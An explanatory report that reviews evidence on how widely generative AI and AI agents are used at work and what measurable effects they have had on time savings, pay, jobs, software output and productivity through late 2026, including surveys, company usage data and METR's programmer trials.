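Since August 2024 the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have run a regular online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. They ask employed people, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The share who answered yes was 33 percent in the third quarter of 2024 and 45 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. It dipped to 31 percent at the end of 2024 and then rose every quarter, by 2.4 points on average. Over the same period the share of all working-age adults who used generative AI for any purpose rose from 45 to 62 percent, according to their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*.

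Other questions in the survey better measure depth of use. Over those two years, the share of workers who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2 to 39.2 percent, and the share of all work hours in which people used it rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. The pollster Gallup, which asks about AI in general, found that 52 percent of US workers used it in the second quarter of 2026 but only 15 percent used it daily, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026).

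The August 2026 round of the economists' survey gave lower numbers. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* puts use for work at 40.5 percent of employed people and 5.3 percent of work hours. The 40.5 percent may count only people who had used it in the past week, in which case it is a slight rise from 39.2 percent. But a change in that figure's definition would not explain why the share of work hours fell by a full percentage point. The dip in late 2024 reversed within months, so one weak round is poor evidence that growth has stopped.

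### How people report the time they save

The survey also asks workers who used generative AI in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it, in brackets from less than one hour to more than four. The economists enter zero for everyone who did not use it, then divide the total hours saved by all the hours that employed people worked. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* reports a share of 1.6 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.2 percent a year later. In August 2026 it was 2.1 percent.

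Averaged over all workers, a saving of 2.2 percent of work hours is a little over 50 minutes in a 40-hour week. About two-fifths of workers had used generative AI that week, so the saving per user was a bit more than two hours. In the survey's early rounds, a third of daily users reported saving at least four hours a week, compared with about a tenth of those who used it one day a week, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025).

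For every 100 hours of work, survey respondents used generative AI for about 6.3 hours and estimated that it saved them 2.2, which implies that the same tasks would have taken 8.5 hours without it. That is 35 percent more output per hour of use, somewhat above the 25 percent implied by the estimate in Narayanan's slides. The figure is not outlandish, since in a 2023 experiment by the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, professionals with ChatGPT took 40 percent less time on short writing assignments. But Noy and Zhang chose tasks that suit a chatbot and timed the work, while the survey relies on people's guesses about how long their tasks would have taken without AI.

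Even an accurate answer would measure time, not output. Suppose an accountant finishes the month's accounts two hours early and reads the news for the rest of the day. She would report two hours saved, but her firm bills its clients the same amount and pays her for the same hours, so its labor productivity has not changed. Bick told the St. Louis Fed that some employers may not know how much time their staff are saving, or even that they use AI. He expects this to be temporary because "sooner or later, firms will realize it" and ask for more work. Other people will have used the software for things they would never have done by hand, such as an unrequested ten-page briefing, and any hours they report for it are hard to call savings.

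Some errors make the estimated benefit too low. Workers may use a chatbot to do better work in the same time, which a question about time saved doesn't measure. If a firm fully automates a task and lays off the people who did it, they are no longer there to report a saving.

Bick and his colleagues used a model of the economy to estimate the potential productivity gain from the time savings, which came to 1.1 percent in the US between 2022 and the second half of 2024. They stressed the word "potential". By a simpler calculation, the rise in time savings from 1.6 to 2.2 percent could have added at most about half a percentage point to output per hour in the year to early 2026, and only if workers had turned every saved hour into extra output. US labor productivity usually grows by between 1 and 3 percent a year, so half a point would matter, but it is a twentieth of the growth Amodei has in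 mind.

### How many firms use AI

Estimates for firms have varied even more than those for workers, mostly because surveys word the question differently. The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Starting in September 2023, the survey asked whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent to about 10 percent by late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

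Anyone who read this series as a measure of all AI use would have badly underestimated that use. A plumbing company that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, for example, is not using it to provide plumbing services. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that in the European Union, where statisticians ask about each purpose separately, only 21 percent of firms that use AI use it in production, while 35 percent use it in marketing and sales. On 17 November 2025 the Census Bureau changed the question's wording to "any of its business functions", and the measured rate jumped from about 10 to 17 percent, although very few firms had started using AI in those weeks.

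The broader question probably still misses much of firms' AI use. European firms are five times as likely to use AI for some purpose as to use it in production. If the same ratio held in the United States, about a third of American firms would have been using AI in early 2025. The European survey names eight specific technologies, including speech and image recognition, which may remind managers of software that a single general question would not.

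After the change, adoption rose steadily from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 19.8 percent in April 2026 and 24.6 percent in the round ending on 4 October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the bureau's figures by the healthcare consultancy Kent Applied. This growth is more trustworthy than the jump because the question stayed the same. Firms also predicted it fairly well. In the bureau's more detailed survey in the winter of 2025–26, described in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026), they expected adoption to reach 22 percent within six months, and in July it was just under that.

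In September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on "Super Intelligence", and since 19 October the survey has asked whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes the new wording. The bureau also replaced its list of examples, which had included machine learning and voice recognition, with one that includes more everyday uses, such as marketing, coding and customer service. The new examples might prompt more firms to say yes, even if the new name puzzles others.

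In the first two rounds with the new wording, 24.2 and then 25.0 percent of businesses said yes. Adoption had been rising by about 0.3 points a round, so the second figure would have been around 25.2 under the old wording. The new wording seems to have made little difference to the yes answers, unless the effects of its two parts offset each other. International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share of businesses that did not know whether they used the technology rose to 13.9 percent, though nobody has established that the new name caused the increase.

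Willison's older chart shows how easily people can misread this series. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a graph in which the share of companies with at least 250 employees using AI appeared to be slipping, from about 14 to 12 percent. By October 2026, the share was 40.7 percent on the broader question, up about ten points since February.

Surveyors also have to choose between counting firms and counting the people who work in them. If a town has nine shops with 10 employees each and a hospital with 910, and only the hospital uses AI, then 10 percent of firms use AI, but 91 percent of workers are employed by a firm that does. If 300 of the hospital's staff use it, 30 percent of the town's workers use AI, and all three figures are correct. The economist Jeffrey Allen compared several real measures from the end of 2025 in a note for the Federal Reserve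 (2026), and *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) explains the differences in much the same way as this example. The table includes Allen's figures and others from the same months.

| Measure | Period | Share using AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, in producing goods or services | October 2025 | 10 |
| US firms, in any business function | End of 2025 | 18 |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32 |
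| US workers, generative AI for their job | End of 2025 | 41 |
| Firms in four countries, as reported by executives | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69 |
| US firms in the Atlanta Fed's survey, weighted by number of employees | End of 2025 | 78 |

Weighting by employees cannot fully explain the gap between 32 and 78 percent, because both figures are weighted that way. The Atlanta Fed surveys senior executives, who may know of uses that the person filling in a Census form does not. Firms that answer the Atlanta Fed's survey may also differ from those that don't.

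Payment records offer a check that does not rely on memory. Ramp, a corporate card provider, counts how many of its business customers pay an AI company. More than half did in September 2026, about twice the Census rate that month, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Ramp's customers are not representative of American businesses, and young technology firms are probably overrepresented. Within that group, the count if anything understates AI use, because it leaves out staff who use free chatbots or AI features included in other software. It also does not measure how much each firm uses AI, and it treats a company with one subscription the same as one with a thousand.

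### Who uses it, between firms and within them

OpenAI's records show depth of use in much more detail. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers organizations that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the version a company manages centrally for its staff, between January 2024 and March 2026. Three of the five researchers work for OpenAI and the other two were paid contractors, so they had access that outsiders lack, but they were working for a company with an interest in the results.

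The total amount of text that ChatGPT produced for these customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organizations that had already signed up by June 2025, it grew about fourfold, so new customers accounted for roughly half of the increase. Growth sped up in early 2026 at the same time for all customers, whether they had joined that year or two years earlier. Chatterji and colleagues infer that something affecting everyone was responsible, not just customers' growing experience with the product. The cause could be a better model, or one that writes longer answers, which would increase the amount of text without any more work getting done.

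Among US public companies in 2024, the median buyer had 2,934 employees and $2.3 billion in revenue, compared with 424 employees and $210 million for the median non-buyer. Buyers also spent more on research. Even within the same industry, companies in the top 5 percent by revenue were 11 percentage points more likely to have bought the product. The study counts a company that uses only a rival's chatbot as a non-buyer, so its results describe who chose OpenAI's most expensive product, which is only a rough guide to who uses AI.

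Among companies that had bought it, large ones used it less per employee than small ones. This could be because a larger share of a big company's staff work in warehouses or shops, or because a product takes longer to spread among 50,000 people than 500. In either case, we can learn little about how many people at a giant firm use AI from a headline that the firm has adopted it. Allen's figure of 78 percent, which gives such firms the most weight, has the same problem.

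Inside these organizations, use reached nearly every kind of office job. Six months after purchase, engineers and other technical staff made up only about 11 percent of weekly users at the average firm, and executives, founders and partners another 9 percent. In a given week, more than half of users had the chatbot help with documents or technical writing. Trainees and early-career employees were the heaviest users, sending eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm, while managers and executives sent fewer. The data did not include how many people each firm employed in each role, so it can't be used to calculate what share of trainees or managers used ChatGPT at all.

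People with the same job also differ a lot. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers about particular tasks in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* and described adoption as "widespread but shallow". Workers in many occupations used generative AI, but in most of them fewer than half did, even for tasks it can do. Two paralegals at neighboring desks may write the same contract summary, one with a chatbot and one without, so the technology itself can't be the only obstacle. The pattern resembles the gap between basic and advanced use of the web in 2000, although this time there is also a gap between individuals.

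### Effects on pay, jobs and output

If chatbots make workers more productive, some of the gain might show up in their pay. The best evidence comes from Denmark, where the government keeps detailed records of people's pay and working hours. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked their answers to those records. They then compared how pay and hours changed after ChatGPT's release for workers who took up chatbots and similar workers who did not.

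Comparing changes in earnings avoids a flaw in Krueger's study of computers and pay. If chatbot users earned 10 percent more than non-users in both 2022 and 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard's method would estimate that chatbots had no effect on earnings, while Krueger's would attribute the full 10 percent to chatbots.

They found no effect on pay or hours, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. That rules out a large change in these occupations, which they had chosen because chatbots seemed likely to affect them, but not a small one. The workers reported saving about 3 percent of their time, and if employers had passed on half of that as higher pay, the study might well have missed it. Employers may also have kept the gain as profit or passed it to customers in lower prices, as Bakos argued competitive firms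 did with computers. The records end in 2024, when chatbots were weaker and fewer people used them.

Executives have seen little change either. Between November 2025 and January 2026, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior managers at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about AI's effects on their own companies. The countries' central banks helped recruit respondents. Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, but 89 percent of executives had seen no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90 percent had seen none on the number of people they employed.

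These answers can be true even if workers are saving 2 percent of their hours. At a company that sells $200,000 of goods per employee, a 2 percent gain is $4,000, and a price rise or a good quarter can easily hide that. So the survey is strong evidence against large effects but weak evidence against small ones. The executives were also light users, averaging 1.5 hours a week.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or a little under half a point a year. American executives were the most optimistic, at 2.25 percent. On average, the executives expected 0.8 percent more output and 0.7 percent fewer employees, so roughly half of the expected productivity gain comes from doing the same work with fewer people. Employees at US firms, asked the same question, expected AI to raise employment by 0.5 percent. Yotzov and colleagues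 reason that managers know their own firms best. That is a fair argument about the present, but a forecast for 2028 also depends on how good AI will be by then, which a food company's finance chief, for example, has no special knowledge of.

Census figures on jobs point the same way. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8 percent reported an increase and 2.6 percent a decrease. Two years later, when far more firms used AI, the figures were 2.3 and 2.0 percent, and 95.7 percent reported no change, according to Tabarrok. Firms that avoided hiring because of AI could also truthfully report no change.

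The most encouraging evidence comes from comparing industries. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, combined surveys of workers and firms in Europe and the United States with official productivity data. Productivity had grown faster in recent years in industries where more people used AI. The relationship was statistically significant and about equally strong in both regions, and firm-level data gave an effect of similar size. They found no clear link between AI adoption and changes in employment.

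Bick and colleagues are right not to claim that AI caused the faster growth. The industries that use AI most, such as software, finance and professional services, were also early to adopt computers and the web, and they employ many graduates. They might have pulled ahead in these years without chatbots. Chatterji and colleagues found signs of such a head start among public companies. Those that later bought ChatGPT Enterprise had already invested more per employee in research, software and organization up to 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. The similarity between Europe and the United States rules out some local explanations, such as a policy that only one of them had, but not a worldwide trend that favors the same industries.

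Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judged that AI's effect on overall productivity growth had been small so far and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. This is consistent with the industry comparison, because a real gain in a few industries can be too small to see in the national total.

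A cleaner test would need a staggered rollout like that of Norwegian broadband, but ChatGPT became available across the United States on a single day. Workers and firms have largely chosen for themselves whether to use it, and those who chose it first were often already doing well.

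## AI agents since 2025

Companies began selling AI agents widely in 2025. An agent takes over the steps that a chatbot leaves to the user, but the user still has to describe the job and check the result. Whether delegating is worth it depends largely on how long the describing and checking take.

### Handing over sixty invoices

Suppose an office manager has to compare 60 supplier invoices with the matching orders before her firm pays them. With a chatbot, she asks how to set up the comparison, copies its formula into a spreadsheet, then opens each invoice and enters the figures herself. With an agent, she points to the folder of invoices and the list of orders and asks for every mismatch. The agent opens the files, reads the totals, builds the spreadsheet and drafts an email to each supplier whose figures look wrong. She reviews the list, opens the doubtful invoices and decides which emails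 to send.

Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, describe this choice with two costs, a fixed cost for each task and a further cost for each step. An agent has the higher fixed cost, because the user has to specify the whole job and review the whole result, but each extra step costs less. The agent is therefore cheaper once the number of steps exceeds

(agent's fixed cost − chatbot's fixed cost) / (chatbot's cost per step − agent's cost per step)

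Say the manager needs 2 minutes to get started with the chatbot and 3 minutes per invoice. With the agent, she needs 20 minutes to brief it and review the list, plus half a minute per invoice for spot checks. The agent takes 18 more minutes up front but saves 2.5 minutes per invoice, so it is faster once she has more than about 7 invoices. For all 60, she needs 182 minutes with the chatbot and 50 with the agent. But if she doesn't trust the agent and spends two and a half minutes checking each invoice, she needs 170 minutes with it, only 12 fewer than with the chatbot.

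Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,106 employed Americans in which 20 percent said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. The figure should be fairly representative because the pollster, Ipsos, recruits its panel by sampling home addresses. However, it covers AI of every kind, and some of these people probably used a chatbot rather than an agent.

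Workers still rarely handed whole tasks to AI. Among workers who design software, 10 percent said AI did most or all of that work, and the share was below 7 percent for each of the survey's nine other tasks. Workers reported saving time on 53 percent of the tasks where AI did most or all of the work and on 37 percent of those where it did only part. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before.

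### Codex inside and outside OpenAI

OpenAI released Codex, its agent for programming and other office work, in April 2025. At first, users could run it only by typing commands. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's records to track Codex's spread until June 2026. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June, an average of nearly 40 percent a month.

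The researchers separated people with personal accounts, people whose employers had bought accounts, and OpenAI's staff. For each group, they calculated the share of active users who had used Codex in the previous 28 days, counting anyone who had used Codex or ChatGPT as active. They also compared how many tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes) each product had generated.

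| Group, 28 days to 11 June 2026 | Active users who used Codex (%) | Output tokens that came from Codex (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | Under 1 | 16.5 |
| Accounts bought by organizations | 17.3 | 63.3 |
| OpenAI staff | Nearly all | 99.8 |

The two columns differ so much because a small share of users generates a large share of the tokens. If 1 percent of personal users produce 16.5 percent of the group's tokens through Codex, each of them generates about 20 times as many tokens there as the average active user generates in ChatGPT. For organizations, the same calculation gives about 10 times as many. About five in six of the companies' staff had not used Codex in a month, so it would be wrong to infer from the token shares alone that most of them had switched to agents.

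The gap also appears within single professions. Among engineers at customer organizations, Codex accounted for 26.8 percent of the average person's tokens but 88.3 percent of the group's total. Among legal staff, the figures were 1.9 and 17.6 percent.

The first column may understate how many people use agents, since ChatGPT can also browse the web and run code. In one week of June, 22 percent of ChatGPT's responses used at least one outside tool, compared with 60 percent of Codex's. Many of these tool uses were simple lookups, but chatbots and agents are still less distinct than they appear in the table.

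### Why one tool spread at three speeds

Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on how capable the models were, it would be similar among OpenAI's staff, employees at its customers' firms and people with personal accounts. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, know the models well, swap tips with colleagues and have managers who want them to use agents. At a customer's firm, an agent may lack permission to open the files it needs, and nobody may have decided who checks its work. People with personal accounts also have less to delegate. Johnston and colleagues cite earlier research in which nearly half of ChatGPT messages asked for information or advice. A question with a one-line answer involves too few steps to be worth briefing an agent.

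In January 2026, OpenAI's engineers already did more than half of their AI work in Codex, but the company's lawyers and recruiters hardly used it. Codex's share of the tokens used by those two departments rose slowly to about 20 percent by early April, then reached 75 percent within a month. The company was running training sessions and collecting feedback at the time, which suggests that a determined employer can greatly shorten the delay in adoption. But OpenAI also released Codex desktop apps and an update aimed at office work in this period, so the training may not explain the whole increase. Few law firms could copy OpenAI's approach anyway, because they don't have the software's developers on staff.

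Users also gave Codex bigger jobs. Johnston and colleagues had a model read a small sample of requests from personal users and estimate how long each would take an experienced person. The share of users who made at least one request estimated to take an hour or more rose from 35.4 percent in December 2025 to 70.2 percent in May 2026. For requests estimated to take a full eight-hour day, the share rose from 2.1 to 25.6 percent. The estimates describe what people asked for, whether or not Codex did it successfully.

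Running several agents at once was still uncommon outside OpenAI. About two-thirds of customers never had two Codex tasks running at the same time in the week the researchers examined, compared with a tenth of OpenAI's staff. Among the staff, 28.6 percent had five or more agents running at once at some point. The median employee's agents ran for 2.5 hours on 11 June, while the heaviest 1 percent of users started about 71 hours of parallel work a day.

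None of these figures measure finished work. The median member of OpenAI's legal staff generated 13 times as many tokens a month in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many, but the lawyers are very unlikely to have handled 13 times as many contracts. Token counts include failed attempts and reports that nobody reads. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that part of the increase came from people switching from chat to a tool that writes more for each request.

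Four of the six researchers worked for OpenAI, which sells Codex, and the other two, professors at Columbia and the University of Pennsylvania, were paid contractors. The user counts are probably sound, since OpenAI knows who has logged in, but the choice of what to count deserves more suspicion. The study did not measure whether customers earned more or got more done.

### What companies say about their agents

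*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on an online survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June. Among respondents at organizations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 percent said their employer was "scaling" AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27 percent in 2025. At smaller organizations the share stayed at 22 percent. Agents had also not spread far within companies. No more than about 12 percent of all respondents reported scaling them in any single function, such as IT or marketing.

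Respondents to McKinsey's survey decided for themselves whether their organizations were "scaling" agents. A bank might qualify because 10,000 employees use agents every day, or because its IT department has moved past a trial. The sample also leans toward AI enthusiasts. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organizations used AI regularly, at a time when the US Census Bureau found AI in about one in five American businesses. McKinsey counts people, many of them at very large firms, while the Census Bureau counts businesses, but McKinsey's percentages clearly don't describe the typical company.

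The year-to-year change is more informative, provided similar people answered both times. With about 600 respondents from large organizations, chance alone would move a result by roughly four points either way, so the 13-point rise is probably real.

McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits if executives believe that their competitors are racing ahead, and also if they believe that buying the software is not enough. Its survey supports both beliefs. Eighty percent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37 percent said it had added anything to their organization's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Only 6 percent attributed at least 5 percent of profit to AI and called its effect significant, a share that was also unchanged. These results may still be accurate, since they agree with surveys of executives by central banks, which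 do not sell consulting.

### Timing programmers with and without AI

Agents have spread furthest in programming. In 2025, METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, ran a randomized trial of whether AI tools made programmers faster (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When allowed AI, most chose Cursor, a code editor with an early agent built in, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

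The programmers took 19 percent longer to finish the tasks with AI than without it. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Economists had predicted a saving of 39 percent, and machine-learning experts 38 percent.

The random assignment makes this unusually good evidence about cause, but the study covers only 16 people, who knew their code extremely well and only 44 percent of whom had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that many of the likely reasons for the slowdown were specific to that setting. The tools also date from the first half of 2025, long before the agents that Johnston and colleagues studied. The finding that remains most useful is the 39-point gap between the programmers' beliefs about their own speed and the measured result, because so much of the other evidence on AI consists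 of such beliefs.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial, and METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced the time their tasks took by 18 percent, with a confidence interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. For the 47 newcomers, the estimate was a 4 percent reduction, with an interval from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase, so both intervals include zero.

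METR itself called this data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour (the first trial had paid $150). Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they kept some tasks out of the study. One reported leaving out tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

A trial that misses a few tasks that AI shortens greatly can miss most of the effect. Suppose AI saves 5 percent on nine tasks of two hours each, cutting the total from 18 hours to 17.1, and shortens a tenth task from 20 hours to 2. The total for all ten falls from 38 hours to 19.1, a saving of about 50 percent, but a trial without the tenth task would measure only 5 percent. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, though it also thinks only a minority of tasks were missing. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025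 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's outside reanalysis of the data, estimates an average speedup of 6 percent, and 12 percent for tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

The 50 percent figure would also mislead, because without AI the programmer might never have done the 20-hour job. METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value by asking 349 technical workers, between February and April 2026, how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI and how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. Someone who has an agent build an elaborate dashboard in an hour may save days of work, but the dashboard may be worth little to the project.

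Even the value figures are probably too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and people who like AI were presumably more likely to reply. METR's employees, who knew about the first trial, gave lower figures than any other group. METR could inspect public work by two of the seven people with the most extreme answers, and it was confident that both had exaggerated. Respondents also put the value gain for March 2025 at 1.3 times, although the only programmers METR was timing that spring worked more slowly with AI.

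METR is looking for cheaper methods than trials. In one attempt, METR (2026) took 5,305 records of seven staff members' Claude Code sessions in January and had a model guess how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. Such a wide range among seven people at one employer leaves a lot of room for error in the guesses.

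### Perplexity's 269 minutes

The main result of the Perplexity study also depends on guesses about human time. Yang and colleagues wrote the study with the company's data, and one of them, Jerry Ma, works there. Perplexity sells a search product that answers questions and, since early 2026, an agent called Computer. The researchers found 10,000 cases where a user had sent nearly the same opening request to both. Search worked for an average of 33 seconds and Computer for 26 minutes. The researchers estimated that a person needed 269 minutes to finish the task with Search and 36 minutes with Computer, or 87 percent less.

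The researchers estimated the human time without timing anyone. They assigned each of the agent's actions the number of minutes a skilled person might need: 5 for a command, 10 for changing a file and 15 for writing a new one. These add up to nearly all of the 269 minutes. The 36 minutes are the agent's 26 plus an assumed 10 for a person to write the request and review the result. This method assumes that a person would take the same steps as the agent. If the agent changed a file six times before getting it right, those changes counted as an hour of human work.

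Yang and colleagues tested how far these assumptions could be off. The agent would still save time if the human minutes were up to 7 times too high, or if the review took up to 24 times as long as assumed. A second estimate, made by a language model from the request alone, put the human time at 227 minutes. The agent therefore seems to save time, but the size of the saving is uncertain. If the human minutes were 3 times too high and the review took 30 minutes, a task would take about 90 minutes without the agent and 56 with it, a saving of 38 percent. In a newsletter post under the same title, Yang advised treating the figures as "approximate orders of magnitude" and noted that the users were early adopters.

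The choice of tasks may also favor the agent. People usually send the same request to a second product because the first answer was not enough, and those are the requests that need an agent.

The study's clearest evidence is how users followed up, because it doesn't depend on time estimates. Users showed clear dissatisfaction after 1.3 percent of Computer's responses and 2.9 percent of Search's. They stayed more involved than talk of "supervising" agents would suggest. In 1,000 pairs of longer sessions, they sent an average of 8.4 follow-up messages to Computer and 7.1 to Search. Reading and replying eight times is hard to do in ten minutes. The mix of messages hardly differed, with requests to verify or revise something making up 24.6 percent of those sent to Computer and 23.6 percent of those sent to Search.

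### More code, slightly more software

Records of programmers' work don't rely on guesses or self-reports. In *AI Agents and Higher-Order Work* (2026), Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied tens of thousands of Cursor users. Sarkar compared companies that already used Cursor with companies that did not, allowing for earlier trends. According to Schulz, in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, a summary on Cursor's own website, companies merged 39 percent more pull requests after the agent became the editor's default mode. A pull request is a package of code changes submitted for approval, and merging it adds them to the product.

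The changes did not get smaller, and programmers did not reverse them significantly more often, so the increase probably did not come just from splitting the same work into smaller changes. More experienced programmers accepted the agent's code more often, perhaps because they gave it clearer tasks or could judge its code faster. But companies chose whether to use Cursor, and those already speeding up may have been the most likely to choose it.

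In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further, from the first line of code to the finished program. They used records of more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code, and Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tool. They matched each programmer who started using a tool with one who had been about equally active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

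The number of commits, the small batches in which programmers save their changes, rose by 40 percent with tools that complete a line of code. It was up 140 percent once programmers also had agents that work alongside them, and 180 percent with agents that work alone. The gain then shrank at almost every later stage. These are the combined effects of all three kinds of tool:

| Measure of work | Level after adoption, as a multiple of the level without AI |
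|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with weak links. A person still has to review the code, decide whether it belongs in the product and prepare the release, and has no more time for this work when AI produces more code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value well below 1 means each is of little use without the other.

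A simplified version with one stage and two equally important inputs shows how much this matters. With an elasticity of 0.25,

output = (0.5 × code^(−3) + 0.5 × human effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

If code rises to 2.8 times its old level and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24 percent. Even an infinite amount of code would raise output by only 26 percent. Better code generation can add almost nothing beyond the 24 percent, and further gains have to come from agents that also take over reviewing and releasing.

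A 30 percent rise in releases would be very large for any industry, but customers may not have benefited as much. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or people may need time to find them.

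The study is not a randomized trial, though its estimate for the oldest kind of tool could be checked against an earlier field experiment. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI could be saving money without anyone releasing an app. Even so, it helps reconcile programmers' reports that they write code several times faster with their employers' reports that little has changed in the accounts, since both may be right.

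### How the forecasts have done

Sam Altman predicted that in 2025 agents would begin to work alongside employees and would materially change what companies produce. The first prediction came true mainly for programmers. OpenAI's own engineers had moved most of their AI use to Codex by January 2026, and 27 percent of McKinsey's large-company respondents were already reporting agents at scale in mid-2025. The second prediction did not come true in 2025. METR measured a slowdown in the first half of the year and an uncertain gain in the second. By the spring of 2026 there was good evidence that programmers who used AI were finishing more software, so Altman's second prediction was roughly a year early for the software industry.

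Outside software, the second part still hadn't come true in November 2026. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) cites Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, as saying that revenue per worker had been flat at large US companies other than the seven biggest technology firms. One personnel executive had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had bought, and some firms were holding agents back because they feared liability.

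People have used AI agents more for paperwork than for hotel bookings, the two errands that OpenAI's Kevin Weil had in mind. Creating documents and similar files made up 18.6 percent of requests to Perplexity's Computer. Travel accounted for under 3 percent of the study's matched tasks. Most Codex use was still software work.

Bill Gates forecast that people would stop choosing a separate app for each task by late 2028. For that to happen, far more than 1 percent of OpenAI's personal users would have to adopt something like Codex, or ChatGPT would have to become that kind of tool.

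Dario Amodei's forecasts of growth and revenue run to 2030 or have no firm date, so they can't be judged yet. The evidence does bear on his explanation for delay, that organizations slow adoption. The sudden change among OpenAI's lawyers and the human bottlenecks described by Demirer and colleagues both fit it. Anthropic has since listed "the natural resistance to change within organizations" among the obstacles to its growth, in its filing to sell shares to the public. His example of the nimble start-up and the slow corporation fits less well with McKinsey's survey, where large companies were ahead and increasing their lead. But most companies with under $1 billion in revenue are not start-ups, and they may have nobody whose job is to set up agents.

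Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that 2027 would look much like 2025. With a few weeks of 2026 left, that holds for company profits and most people's use of agents, but no longer for programmers, some of whom would not work without AI even for $50 an hour.

Respondents to McKinsey's survey made the forecast that is easiest to check. In 2025, 32 percent of those whose organizations used AI expected it to shrink their workforce within a year. In 2026, 14 percent said it had, and 39 percent expected cuts in the coming year. If the ratio of reported to expected cuts stays the same, about 17 percent will report cuts in 2027.

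## Why productivity gains arrive years after adoption

Programmers with AI agents write far more code than before, but their companies release only somewhat more software, because people still have to review the code and prepare each release. Similarly, many American factory owners in the 1890s replaced a steam engine with an electric motor but left the rest of the factory alone, and they saved little. Their factories became much more productive only in the 1920s, after owners had rearranged the work around the motors. Economists have used this episode to explain why computers took so long to raise productivity, and some now apply it to AI.

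### From one engine to a motor on every machine

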